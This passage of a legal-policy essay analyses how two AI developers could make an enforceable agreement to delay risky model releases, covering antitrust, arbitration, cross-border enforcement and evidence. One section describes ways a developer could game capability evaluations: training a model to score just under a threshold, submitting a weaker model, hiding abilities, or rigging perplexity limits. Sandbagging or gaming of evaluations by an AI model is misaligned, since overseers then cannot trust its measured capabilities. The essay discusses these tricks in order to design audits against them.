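The trial judge didn't accept this as conclusive, partly because China had told the World Trade Organization that it had stopped controlling vitamin C exports in 2002. The case went to trial, and the producers lost in 2013. An appeals court overturned the judgment in 2016, holding that an American judge must accept a foreign government's reasonable account of its own law.

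In 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule, holding that a judge owes a foreign government's statement "respectful consideration" but is not bound by it. The Court told judges to consider how clear, thorough and well supported the statement is, its context and purpose, how transparent the country's legal system is, what authority the body that issued it has, and whether it fits what the government has said before.

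The appeals court reconsidered the question with this guidance and decided in 2021, by two votes to one, that Chinese law had required the companies to fix prices and cut quantities. It found that they could not obey both countries' laws and ordered the case dismissed out of international comity, the respect courts show to other states' laws. The dissenting judge did not think Chinese law had compelled what the companies did.

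So foreign law can defeat an American antitrust claim only if it requires the conduct. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), London reinsurers argued that their agreements were lawful under British law. The Supreme Court let the claims go ahead because British law had not required the agreements, so the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws. A developer that slowed down to honour the voluntary commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance would be in the same position.

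If Beijing wanted to protect B, it would do best to publish a binding rule before the delay starts, issue it through a body with clear legal power, and tell international organisations the same thing. A ministry letter written after the lawsuit begins might still work, as it did for the vitamin producers after 16 years of litigation.

European law is less settled on this point. The Court of Justice has accepted that companies don't breach article 101 if national legislation leaves them no choice. *Wood Pulp* left open whether a foreign government's order has the same effect. An EU country also can't simply order a cartel, because the treaties oblige national authorities to disregard a law that requires one.

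### What the authorities have said about pacing

On 16 September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that if the people developing the technology want to slow down on self-improving models, "then we should be too". She promised to invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how Europe could support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", a phrase that also appears in the Commission's summary of the speech, *State of the Union 2026* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* that von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting and named no companies.

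The Commission's summary doesn't mention competition law in its passage on AI. Companies can rely on an EU institution's assurances only if they are precise and unconditional, and an invitation to talk doesn't meet that test. Von der Leyen also wanted to work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluating models and verifying safety. *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, who thinks Brussels still lacks clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems. Clear red lines would help A and B, because they could defend a threshold set by Brussels more easily than one they had invented.

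Competition enforcers sound less keen. Two days before the speech, Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice-president responsible for competition, said the EU must keep its rules for large technology companies and AI even if they cause conflict with other countries (RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026)), so an American exemption would probably not persuade her. Later that month, Europe's top antitrust enforcer argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, while a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. If the Commission holds to that view, A and B will struggle to prove that reducing competition between them benefits consumers. The British and Chinese competition authorities do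 not appear to have taken a public position on pacing agreements.

The allied version also needs a European developer that wants to sign. The French company Mistral is the obvious candidate, but it opposes the American proposal and has accused leading companies of using the moment to consolidate their position and promote rules that favour them. France's economy minister, Roland Lescure, said the self-interest was obvious because the leader wants everyone behind it to slow down so that it can stay first. Both statements come from *欧洲人士质疑美企提议放缓AI研发是“出于私利”* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, which quoted only critics and left out von der Leyen's speech of three days earlier.

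## Choose the governing law and the court or arbitrator

Suppose B releases its model 45 days after the Evaluator received it, without waiting for clearance. An order to withdraw the model would be useful to A for another 135 days, but the six clauses A signed with B don't specify who could issue one. Without further clauses, the developers would first have to argue over which court should hear the case and which country's law it should apply, and that argument could last longer than the 135 days.

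A choice-of-law clause names the governing law, which determines what the contract means and whether B broke it. A choice-of-forum clause names the court or arbitrator that hears the dispute. The two need not match, so arbitrators in Singapore can apply New York law. But A and B cannot use these clauses to avoid competition law, which judges apply to agreements that affect markets in their jurisdiction, whatever law the parties chose.

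### One country's courts

In the domestic version, A and B can choose almost any state's law. New York and Delaware even let companies with no other link to the state choose its law for large contracts. American courts also usually respect a choice of forum. In *The Bremen* (1972), the Supreme Court made a Houston drilling company take its claim against a German towing firm to London because the contract required it.

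A might well end up in a state court. Federal courts hear ordinary contract disputes only between citizens of different states, and many American technology companies are citizens of Delaware, where they are incorporated. B's antitrust defence wouldn't move the case to a federal court, so a state judge could be the first to rule on whether a safety agreement violates the Sherman Act.

A full trial would probably take a year or more, so A would ask for a preliminary injunction, which would keep the model off the market until the trial. A judge can grant a temporary version within days. But A has to show that it is likely to win. B would immediately raise its antitrust defence, and the judge would have to assess it from hurried written arguments. If the judge has serious doubts about the clause, the model stays on sale, and by the time of the trial A can realistically ask only for money.

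If A wins, it can use the judgment anywhere in the United States. A Delaware judgment is entitled to "full faith and credit" in Virginia, where B might have a data centre. But an American court must first decide whether to recognise a foreign judgment. Wang (2026), in *Foreign Judgments in U.S. Courts*, describes a dispute over a contract that a Japanese company called a forgery. By the time the dispute reached a federal court in California, courts in three countries had already ruled on it and disagreed about whether the contract was genuine.

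### Taking a judgment across a border

Two treaties drafted by the Hague Conference on Private International Law are meant to make court judgments easier to enforce abroad. The 2005 convention applies when companies have agreed that only one court may hear their disputes. That court must take the case, and courts in other member countries must decline it and enforce the resulting judgment. The 2019 convention covers many judgments in cases without such an agreement, as HSF Kramer's *Hague 2019 Judgments Convention comes into force in UK* (2025) explains.

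The *HCCH Monthly Update* (2026) for March counted 38 countries and the European Union as parties to the 2005 convention, and 33 of the Conference's members as parties to the 2019 convention. Britain and the EU have joined both. The United States has signed both, but neither it nor China has ratified either one.

The treaties would therefore help A only if it agreed to sue outside the United States. In the allied version, A and B could choose the English courts, and a French or German court would have to enforce the English judgment against B's assets. Competition law would still be a problem because both treaties largely exclude it. The 2005 convention would cover A's contract claim, but it lets a court refuse to enforce a judgment to the extent that the judgment rests on a ruling about competition law. If the English judge rejected B's antitrust defence, B could try to use that ruling to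 resist enforcement in France.

The 2019 convention covers some judgments against cartels, including those that restrict output, if the conduct and its effects both occurred in the country whose court gave the judgment. Customers who won damages in Paris over a French delay might therefore be able to enforce their judgment against A and B in London.

The United States and China have no treaty on judgments. A Chinese court will recognise an American judgment only on the basis of reciprocity, which broadly means that American courts would do the same for a Chinese one. China Justice Observer's *List of China's Cases on Recognition of Foreign Judgments* (2019), in its September 2024 update, shows how this has worked:

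| | Decisions found | Recognised | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| American judgments in Chinese courts | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Chinese judgments in American courts | 10 | 6 | 2 |

Twenty-two decisions are too few to give A reliable odds, and the list contains only cases its editors could find. China Justice Observer's *December 2025 Update* (2025) includes one more, in which a Chinese court refused to enforce an American default judgment (one against a defendant who did not appear) because the companies had agreed to arbitrate.

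Chinese courts recognised and enforced 972 foreign judgments in 2025, twice as many as the year before, according to *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II* (Zhu, 2026). This official figure is less relevant to A because most of the judgments were probably divorces. China Justice Observer's list, which leaves out divorces, has only 120 cases across all years and 26 foreign countries and regions.

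A could avoid the need for recognition by suing B in China, but it would be asking a Chinese judge to slow down a Chinese developer for an American rival's benefit. Few foreigners choose Chinese courts when they don't have to. Zhu notes that in 2025, Chinese courts received only 23 cases that had no substantial connection to China and came to them because the parties had agreed to use them.

Singapore's courts are a better choice for the US–China version. China Justice Observer found that Chinese courts had recognised five of six Singaporean judgments by September 2024. Singapore has also joined the 2005 convention, so its judgments are enforceable in Europe. Hong Kong's courts are another option because many of their judgments can be enforced on the mainland under an arrangement in force since January 2024.

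### Arbitration and the New York Convention

Arbitrators call their decisions awards. More than 170 countries, including the United States, China, Britain and every EU member, have promised under the New York Convention of 1958 to enforce awards made in other countries. A court may refuse only if:

- the arbitration agreement was invalid or a party had no capacity to make it;
- the loser had no proper notice or could not present its case;
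- the award deals with matters the parties did not agree to arbitrate;
- the choice of arbitrators or the procedure broke the parties' agreement;
- the award is not yet binding, or a court in the country where it was made has set it aside;
- the enforcing country's law doesn't allow arbitration of that kind of dispute;
- enforcement would violate that country's public policy.

A court can't refuse to enforce an award because the arbitrators misread the contract or got the facts wrong. If arbitrators wrongly find that B's model scored 70, B still has to pay. Companies accept that risk in exchange for a decision they can enforce in most countries.

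The parties also choose a seat, the place whose courts supervise the arbitration and can set the award aside. The arbitrators can still hold hearings by video or in another city.

A typical arbitration is too slow to help A during the 180 days. Most large arbitration centres can appoint an emergency arbitrator within a day or two, and the arbitrator usually decides within about two weeks. When Yahoo tried to postpone moving its search advertising in Taiwan and Hong Kong to Microsoft's system in 2013, an emergency arbitrator ordered it to go ahead, and a federal judge in New York confirmed the order. But the New York Convention doesn't clearly cover provisional orders, so A would need help from courts where B operates. B also has the evidence, and A would face additional obstacles in getting it from China.

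Arbitration is also private, which matters because a dispute over an unreleased model could reveal what the model can do. Hong Kong law prohibits the parties from disclosing the proceedings, with some exceptions, and English and Singaporean courts impose a similar duty. American law imposes no general duty of confidentiality, so if the arbitration were seated in New York, A and B would have to write one into their contract. But if B breached the agreement by releasing a dangerous model, confidentiality could keep the public from learning of the breach. A and B should therefore allow each other to report any dispute to regulators.

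### How often Chinese courts enforce awards

A Chinese court that wants to refuse a foreign arbitral award must first refer the case to a higher court, and only the Supreme People's Court can approve the refusal. The system dates from 1995 and makes it harder for a local court to protect a local company. In 2024 the Supreme People's Court reviewed 28 arbitration cases referred by lower courts and rejected the proposed refusal or annulment in 18. Only two of the 28 cases concerned foreign awards.

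Those figures come from the Supreme People's Court's *商事仲裁司法审查年度报告（2024）* (2025), an annual report on arbitration. According to the report, Chinese courts closed 42 cases about foreign awards in 2024 and refused none. They also closed 62 cases about awards from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. They enforced 53 and refused three, and the applicants withdrew the other six.

The lack of refusals doesn't mean that all 42 applicants succeeded. In one of the report's examples, a court dismissed an application to enforce an award from the International Chamber of Commerce because the applicant had not had documents authenticated by the Chinese embassy in Mauritania. The report doesn't count that dismissal as a refusal, and it doesn't give the number of foreign awards the courts enforced. Even after a court recognizes an award, the winner may be unable to collect because the loser has hidden its money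 or run out of it.

Zhu reports that Chinese courts approved the recognition and enforcement of 108 foreign awards in 2025. This figure may include awards from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, since the 42 and 62 cases in 2024 add up to a similar total of 104. If it does, little has changed since 2024.

Even with these limits, the record is good. An American developer has a much better chance of enforcing an ordinary commercial award against a Chinese company in a Chinese court than of enforcing an American judgment there. But the delay clause is unusual, and none of the example foreign awards in the Supreme People's Court's report involves competition law.

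### Can arbitrators decide whether the agreement is lawful?

B would tell the arbitrators that the delay clause violates competition law. If they had no power to decide that, the arbitration could not get past B's first defence. American courts once denied arbitrators this power. In 1968 a federal appeals court held in *American Safety* that antitrust claims were too important to the public for arbitrators to decide.

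The U.S. Supreme Court changed this for international contracts in *Mitsubishi Motors Corp. v. Soler Chrysler-Plymouth, Inc.* (1985). Soler, a car dealer in Puerto Rico, ordered more Mitsubishi cars than it could sell. Mitsubishi held back 966 of them and asked a court to send the dispute to arbitration in Japan, as their contract required. Soler replied that Mitsubishi and a Swiss subsidiary of Chrysler had conspired to divide markets by stopping Soler from reselling the cars in the mainland United States and Latin America.

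The justices voted five to three to send the antitrust claim to the arbitrators in Japan. The majority said that arbitrators could handle complicated cases and that companies would choose competent ones. It also relied on American courts being able to check, when asked to enforce an award, that the arbitrators had considered the antitrust claims and "actually decided them". Justice Stevens, dissenting, objected to sending an accusation of an international cartel in the American market to a tribunal in Tokyo.

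The contract between Soler and Mitsubishi chose Swiss law, so the American government worried that the arbitrators might ignore the Sherman Act. Mitsubishi's lawyer conceded that American law applied to the antitrust claims. The Court added in a footnote that if the choice of forum and the choice of law together deprived a party of antitrust remedies in advance, it would have "little hesitation in condemning the agreement as against public policy". Choosing Swiss law and a distant tribunal would therefore not help A and B get around the Sherman Act.

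Chinese courts, by contrast, now hear antitrust claims despite arbitration clauses. The high court of Jiangsu province held in 2016 that a distributor's antitrust claim against Samsung could not go to arbitration. In June 2019 Beijing's high court ruled the opposite in a distributor's case against the oil company Shell. Two months later the Supreme People's Court agreed with the Jiangsu court in a different case against Shell, brought by a company called Huili, and in June 2024 it overturned the Beijing ruling (MLex's *Shell's antitrust dispute with Changlin ruled non-arbitrable by China's top court*, 2024). Under rules issued that month, an arbitration clause cannot stop a Chinese court from hearing an antitrust suit.

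Agreements between competitors seem unlikely to escape this rule. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *China's Top Court Says No to Arbitrability of Private Antitrust Actions* suggested they might, because it treated *Huili* as a case about restrictions that a supplier imposed on its distributor. But Bird & Bird's *Navigating through the Judicial Interpretation on Civil Antitrust Litigation (PRC)* describes *Huili* as a dispute about a horizontal monopoly, meaning an agreement among competitors, and the 2024 rules make no exception for either kind of agreement.

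A's better argument is that its claim is for breach of contract and competition law comes up only as B's defence. The Kluwer post supports this distinction, suggesting that claims are more suitable for arbitration the more closely they relate to performance of the contract. No Chinese court has settled the point for foreign awards. *Updated Judicial Interpretations for Antitrust Disputes*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, lists as open questions whether arbitrators can decide related contract claims and how China will treat a foreign award with antitrust elements.

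B could also exploit the uncertainty by suing first in China. It would probably have to ask for a concrete ruling, such as that the contract is void and that it owes A nothing. Chinese courts dismiss suits that ask only for a declaration that an agreement is a monopoly if the declaration would not resolve an actual dispute. If B won, a later award in A's favour would contradict a Chinese judgment. In 2008 the Supreme People's Court approved a refusal to enforce a Paris award in favour of Hemofarm, a Serbian drug company, partly because the arbitrators had ruled on matters that a Chinese court had already decided. A might ask a court elsewhere to order B to drop the Chinese suit, but such orders have led to clashes between courts in patent cases.

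### Awards that break competition law

Benetton, the clothing company, tried the defence that B would use. In 1986 its Dutch company licensed Eco Swiss of Hong Kong and Bulova of New York to make watches under its name for eight years. It ended the licence three years early, and arbitrators in the Netherlands ordered it to pay Eco Swiss $23.75 million and Bulova $2.8 million. Benetton then asked the Dutch courts to annul the award, arguing that the licence had illegally divided the European market by barring Eco Swiss from selling the watches in Italy and Bulova from selling them in the other member states. Nobody had raised this during the arbitration.

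In *Eco Swiss v Benetton International* (1999), the European Court of Justice held that if national law requires a court to annul arbitration awards that violate public policy, the court must also annul awards that breach what is now article 101. It added that article 101 may count as public policy under the New York Convention, which matters for awards made outside Europe. So a company that broke its contract could challenge the damages it owed by arguing that its own agreement was illegal. But Benetton couldn't challenge an earlier award that had found it liable, because it had missed the three-month deadline and the court held that EU law didn't override it.

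National courts differ in how closely they check awards. *Courts in France and Belgium confirm limited review of awards under European competition law* (Mourre, 2010) described courts that looked only briefly at the arbitrators' reasoning. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that German courts must fully check whether an award complies with the central rules of competition law. In the allied version, A might therefore be able to enforce an award in Paris but not in Munich.

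American courts generally accept arbitrators' decisions on whether an agreement violates antitrust law. In *Baxter v. Abbott* (2003), a federal appeals court enforced an award that kept Baxter from selling an anaesthetic in the United States, despite Baxter's argument that this was an illegal division of the market. The arbitrators had considered and rejected that argument, and the court held that their decision bound the two companies. It did not bind the government, other companies or customers.

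So if arbitrators in New York wrongly found the delay clause lawful, A might still collect from an American B. But the award would not bind the subscribers in *Buist*, who never signed the contract and could ask a jury to find the same clause illegal and award treble damages. An order to withdraw the model would be riskier for A than an award of money, because customers could cite the order as proof that the agreement had reduced output.

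Suppose that, in the US–China version of the payoff example, arbitration raises A's chance of collecting under a lawful agreement from one in ten to six in ten. B still waits only if its expected payment exceeds the 1 it gains by releasing early.

| Chance that the clause survives competition law | B's expected payment | What B does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.80 | Waits |
| 80% (with an American exemption) | 1.44 | Waits |
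| 40% (the same, but with only an even chance under Chinese law) | 0.72 | Releases early |
| 30% (no exemption) | 0.54 | Releases early |

These odds are invented, but whatever the real ones are, A and B should settle whether the clause is lawful in both countries before they spend much time choosing arbitrators. When the duty is clearly lawful, cross-border arbitration can work well, as it did for unions that brought claims against clothing brands under a factory-safety agreement in Bangladesh.

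### Where to seat the arbitration

For the US–China version, the main choices are New York, London, Singapore and Hong Kong. All four have experienced arbitrators and courts that rarely interfere in arbitration.

| Seat | How the award reaches mainland China | Can mainland courts freeze assets during the case? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | New York Convention | Generally no | It is in A's home country, so B may refuse |
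| London | New York Convention | Generally no | An appeal on English law is possible unless the parties exclude it |
| Singapore | New York Convention | Generally no | A has to wait for an award before it can act in China |
| Hong Kong | Separate arrangement with the mainland, modelled on the Convention | Yes, since October 2019 | A may doubt its independence from Beijing |

Chinese courts have enforced awards from at least two of the others. In cases from the Supreme People's Court's report, Shanghai's maritime court enforced a London shipping arbitrator's award, and another court upheld a Singapore tribunal's notice to a Shanghai company by courier and email.

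But only Hong Kong lets A ask a mainland court to freeze B's assets, preserve evidence or stop B's conduct before the arbitrators decide, as long as one of several approved centres runs the case. In 2024, mainland courts granted 98.9% of requests for protective measures across all arbitrations. Nearly all of those arbitrations were presumably domestic, so the rate for a request to take a Chinese AI model off the market is probably lower.

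Businesses still use Hong Kong as a seat, though American companies have worried about its courts since Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020. The city's main arbitration centre received a record 388 arbitration filings in 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *HKIAC's 2025 Statistics Highlight Record Caseload* (2026). For a contract dispute over money, Hong Kong is probably the best choice for A. If A thinks Beijing would take an interest in the case, Singapore is safer, but A gives up the early help from mainland courts.

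With Hong Kong as the seat, A and B could add these clauses:

> 7. English law governs this contract, except that Hong Kong law governs clause 8.
> 8. Three arbitrators seated in Hong Kong, under the rules of the Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre, will decide all disputes about this contract. The chair will be neither American nor Chinese.
> 9. The arbitrators, or an emergency arbitrator, may order a developer to withdraw a model. They must decide any defence based on a competition law that applies to this contract.
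> 10. Either developer may report a dispute to any public authority.
> 11. Each developer makes this contract as a commercial act and waives any immunity for itself and its assets.

The second sentence of clause 9 is there because of *Mitsubishi* and *Eco Swiss*. If the arbitrators have visibly dealt with competition law, an American court will probably accept their decision on it, and a European court will have less reason to reexamine the issue.

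### If a developer belongs to a state

The last clause matters if B is state-owned, because states and some bodies they own can claim immunity from foreign courts. Under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, a company qualifies for immunity only if the state directly owns a majority of its shares. A private company such as DeepSeek would not qualify, nor would a subsidiary of a state-owned group. Even a company that qualifies has no immunity from suits over its commercial activity in the United States, or from the enforcement of arbitration awards under the New York Convention.

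Seizing a state's property is harder than winning a case against it, because American law protects some state assets even after a judgment, including a foreign central bank's own funds and military property. A should therefore get a waiver that covers seizure as well as lawsuits. China also gave up absolute immunity for foreign states in a law that took effect in January 2024, so its courts can now hear commercial claims against them.

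In Hong Kong, B would be claiming immunity from the courts of its own country. Bodies that are part of China's central government can claim what is still called crown immunity there. In 2017 a Hong Kong judge rejected such a claim by China National Coal Group, which the central government owned, because the state had too little control over how the company ran its business day to day. An AI company would probably fail for the same reason. A government research institute that trained its own models would have a better claim, so A should be more cautious about signing with one.

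## Make a breach provable, at home and abroad

To win in Hong Kong, A has to prove that B's model scored 70 or more, that the Evaluator had not cleared it, and that B released it within 180 days. Anyone who can use the model can prove the release, but the score is harder to prove. B may have trained the model to score 69 or submitted a weaker one for testing, and the evidence of that would be on B's servers.

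Doubts about proof lower B's expected payment, as doubts about legality or collection do. In the US–China version with an American exemption, B expected to pay 1.44 under arbitration for an early release that gained it 1. If A can prove only half of all breaches, B expects to pay 0.72 and releases early. To deter B, A must be able to prove about seven breaches in ten. In the domestic version, where the expected payment was 2.4, a little over four in ten would be enough.

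### What the contract should measure

A contract could set a threshold for the computing power used to train a model. Developers know roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, and a big run leaves evidence such as chip purchases and electricity bills. California's SB 53 already uses such a threshold. But each year, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power, a trend that the research group Epoch AI studies. Models trained below a fixed threshold therefore gradually become more capable.

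The contract would also need rules for counting computing power. Keep the Future Human, a proposal for legal limits on computing power, includes in a distilled model's total the larger model that supplied its training data, but not discarded trial runs. Without the rule on distillation, B could train a huge model in private, use its answers to train a small one, and report only the small run.

The test score in A and B's contract measures the danger more directly, but it depends on how the Evaluator runs the test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that a weaker model can beat a stronger one if the software around it (the harness) is better. She adds that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Schedule 1 should therefore fix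 the harness and the number of attempts. It should also let the Evaluator train the model further before scoring it, to bring out abilities that B has suppressed or that an ordinary user would not find.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. A tester feeds the model a document one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and records the probability the model gave to each token that came next. The log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens, where *p* is that probability. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a better model would score lower.

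### The argument over perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. He also published the scores of 13 OpenAI models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. They work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

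Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded a limit. A court could not enforce an agreement that left these terms open.

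Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. He added that a limit on loss would be easy to game and would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning.

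Results from OpenAI's models support his point about what loss misses. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight models (those anyone can download) with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. He is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

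The companies' scores are also hard to compare. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, which Anthropic presumably cannot use. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. If two models each have a total loss of 700 on the same document, a company that splits it into 1,000 tokens reports 0.70 per token, while one that splits it into 1,250 reports 0.56. A and B could fix both problems by measuring loss per character on a shared set of documents.

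Gaming is harder to fix. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite and it complies with any perplexity limit. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover would want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to recover abilities the company had hidden. They still support a perplexity limit as a start, if a reasonable third party decides disputes.

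That may be good enough for a voluntary standard, which the companies can amend whenever someone finds a loophole, but it is a worse basis for a contract. The delay clause works only if the arbitrators can rely on a number. If B can get the number it wants through technical choices, A has to show that the number is misleading, which usually means proving what B's engineers intended. Larsen and colleagues doubt that anyone can always define gaming, since a company might have honest reasons to change how it splits text or what it trains a model to predict. An express ban would lead to a dispute about what it covers. Meanwhile A, which kept to the spirit of the agreement, would be waiting while B sold its model.

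A developer can game the test score too, but it should remain the trigger because it measures a danger that a court or a competition authority would recognise. The other two measures are more useful as checks. If B's computing records show a large training run that matches no model B handed over, the Evaluator can ask where that model is. If a model scores 69 but predicts text much better than earlier models that scored 80, the Evaluator has reason to look for hidden abilities.

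### What an embedded evaluator could testify to

An inspector who already works inside B could find such things before any lawsuit. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees have desks, company equipment and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides which information falls into those categories.

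In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and did so. Anthropic's reason is fair for a public report, but if B had the same power in a dispute with A, it could remove the evidence A needed to prove a breach. The contract should let the arbitrators and an independent expert see all the evidence, while A sees only the conclusions.

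Evaluators make better witnesses on facts than on forecasts. METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and B's lawyers would use that to attack any opinion about how capable a model was. They would find it harder to dispute when training ended or what the Evaluator's test showed. Evaluators can also check a company's own account. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion because of other evidence. In a 2025 review, METR had also relied on internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. American courts generally let a company's opponent use what the company's employees said about their work, so notes of such interviews could count against B.

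The arbitrators would also ask how independent the witness is. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has close social ties to AI companies, too few staff, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed the ties. The lack of authority is the most serious objection to Anthropic's voluntary arrangement, but A and B's contract largely meets it, because B would owe A the access and could not withdraw it without a breach. A law could also remove the problem, and Amodei included embedded evaluators among his November principles for legislation.

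### Forcing a developer to hand over evidence

If A has to sue without an inspector's help, it will want American procedure. In the domestic version, a federal court can make B hand over relevant emails, training logs and test results, and make its engineers answer questions under oath before trial. This process, called discovery, can take many months, although a judge can speed it up for an urgent request. State courts have similar rules. Judges usually protect trade secrets by letting only outside lawyers and experts see them. If B deliberately destroyed electronic records to keep them from A, a federal judge may presume that the records would have hurt B's case.

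English courts also make companies disclose documents that hurt their own case, but they do not routinely let lawyers question witnesses before trial. In France and Germany, each side relies mainly on its own evidence, though a judge may order the other side to produce particular documents. China has no general discovery either. A Chinese judge can order B to produce a document it holds and, if B refuses without good reason, accept A's account of the contents. That helps only if A already knows enough to describe the document. International arbitrators usually allow requests for specific documents or narrow categories, and they can also draw conclusions from a refusal.

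American courts can order a company within their jurisdiction to disclose documents held abroad. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), Americans hurt in a plane crash in Iowa sued the plane's French makers, who objected that French law made it a crime to hand over the documents. The Supreme Court held that the treaty on taking evidence abroad was optional and that French law did not remove an American court's power to order disclosure. In the allied version, A could use that rule against a French B in an American court, though not in an arbitration in Paris.

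American courts can also help a case abroad. Under section 1782 of title 28 of the United States Code, a federal court may order a person in its district to provide evidence for "a foreign or international tribunal". That could help A if B had rented computing power from an American cloud company, whose records would show when B trained its model. But in *ZF Automotive v. Luxshare* (2022), the Supreme Court limited this help to cases before governmental bodies. Luxshare, a Hong Kong company, alleged fraud in its purchase of two car-parts units from ZF's American subsidiary and wanted documents from Michigan for an arbitration in Munich. The Court unanimously refused, because the arbitrators' authority came from a private contract.

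So A could not use section 1782 for the Hong Kong arbitration. If A and B had chosen Singapore's courts, A could ask a federal judge for the cloud records, and the judge would have discretion to grant the request. Arbitrators sitting in New York can also summon American witnesses under a different law. The parties can't easily have both American help with evidence and Hong Kong's access to mainland courts, so A should choose the seat partly by where it expects to find the evidence.

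### Laws that stop evidence at the border

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without official approval. In serious cases, officials can fine a violator up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and suspend its business. The article does not mention private arbitrators, and Hong Kong is not a foreign country, so the Hong Kong seat may avoid the problem, though B could not be sure. American judges don't always accept Chinese law as an excuse for withholding evidence. The design firm Cadence accused Syntronic of using its software without paying, and in 2022 a federal court in California ordered Syntronic to send computers from China for inspection despite its objections under China's privacy law. B might still withhold its data if it preferred the American court's penalty to the Chinese one.

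Chinese laws on state secrets and espionage are a bigger obstacle because they can stop an inspector from working at all. They cover material related to national security so broadly that an inspector could not know in advance what was safe to copy. In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five local employees. The authorities released them two years later. Few American evaluators would send staff to Hangzhou without a written guarantee from the Chinese government.

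American law restricts inspection as well. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in San Francisco. The government can impose new limits overnight. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic could not easily separate users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Under such an order, A could not have let a British evaluator, or an American evaluator's foreign staff, test its model.

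The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies that Americans may not supply with controlled goods or technology without a licence. Zhipu has been on it since January 2025. An American developer may still sign a contract with a listed company and exchange published information, but the listing can deter lawful cooperation. After the Department listed Huawei in 2019, the engineering association IEEE briefly barred Huawei's staff from reviewing papers. In 2020 the Department issued a rule that let American companies share technology with Huawei for work on standards, and a similar rule could protect shared AI tests. The Treasury's sanctions list is much stricter. Americans may do almost no business with anyone on it, so A could not sign the contract if B were on that list.

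In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, or technology that is already public. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. An evaluator in Singapore could therefore probably test B's model over the internet, but might not be able to receive its weights or training code, which an auditor needs to check for gaming.

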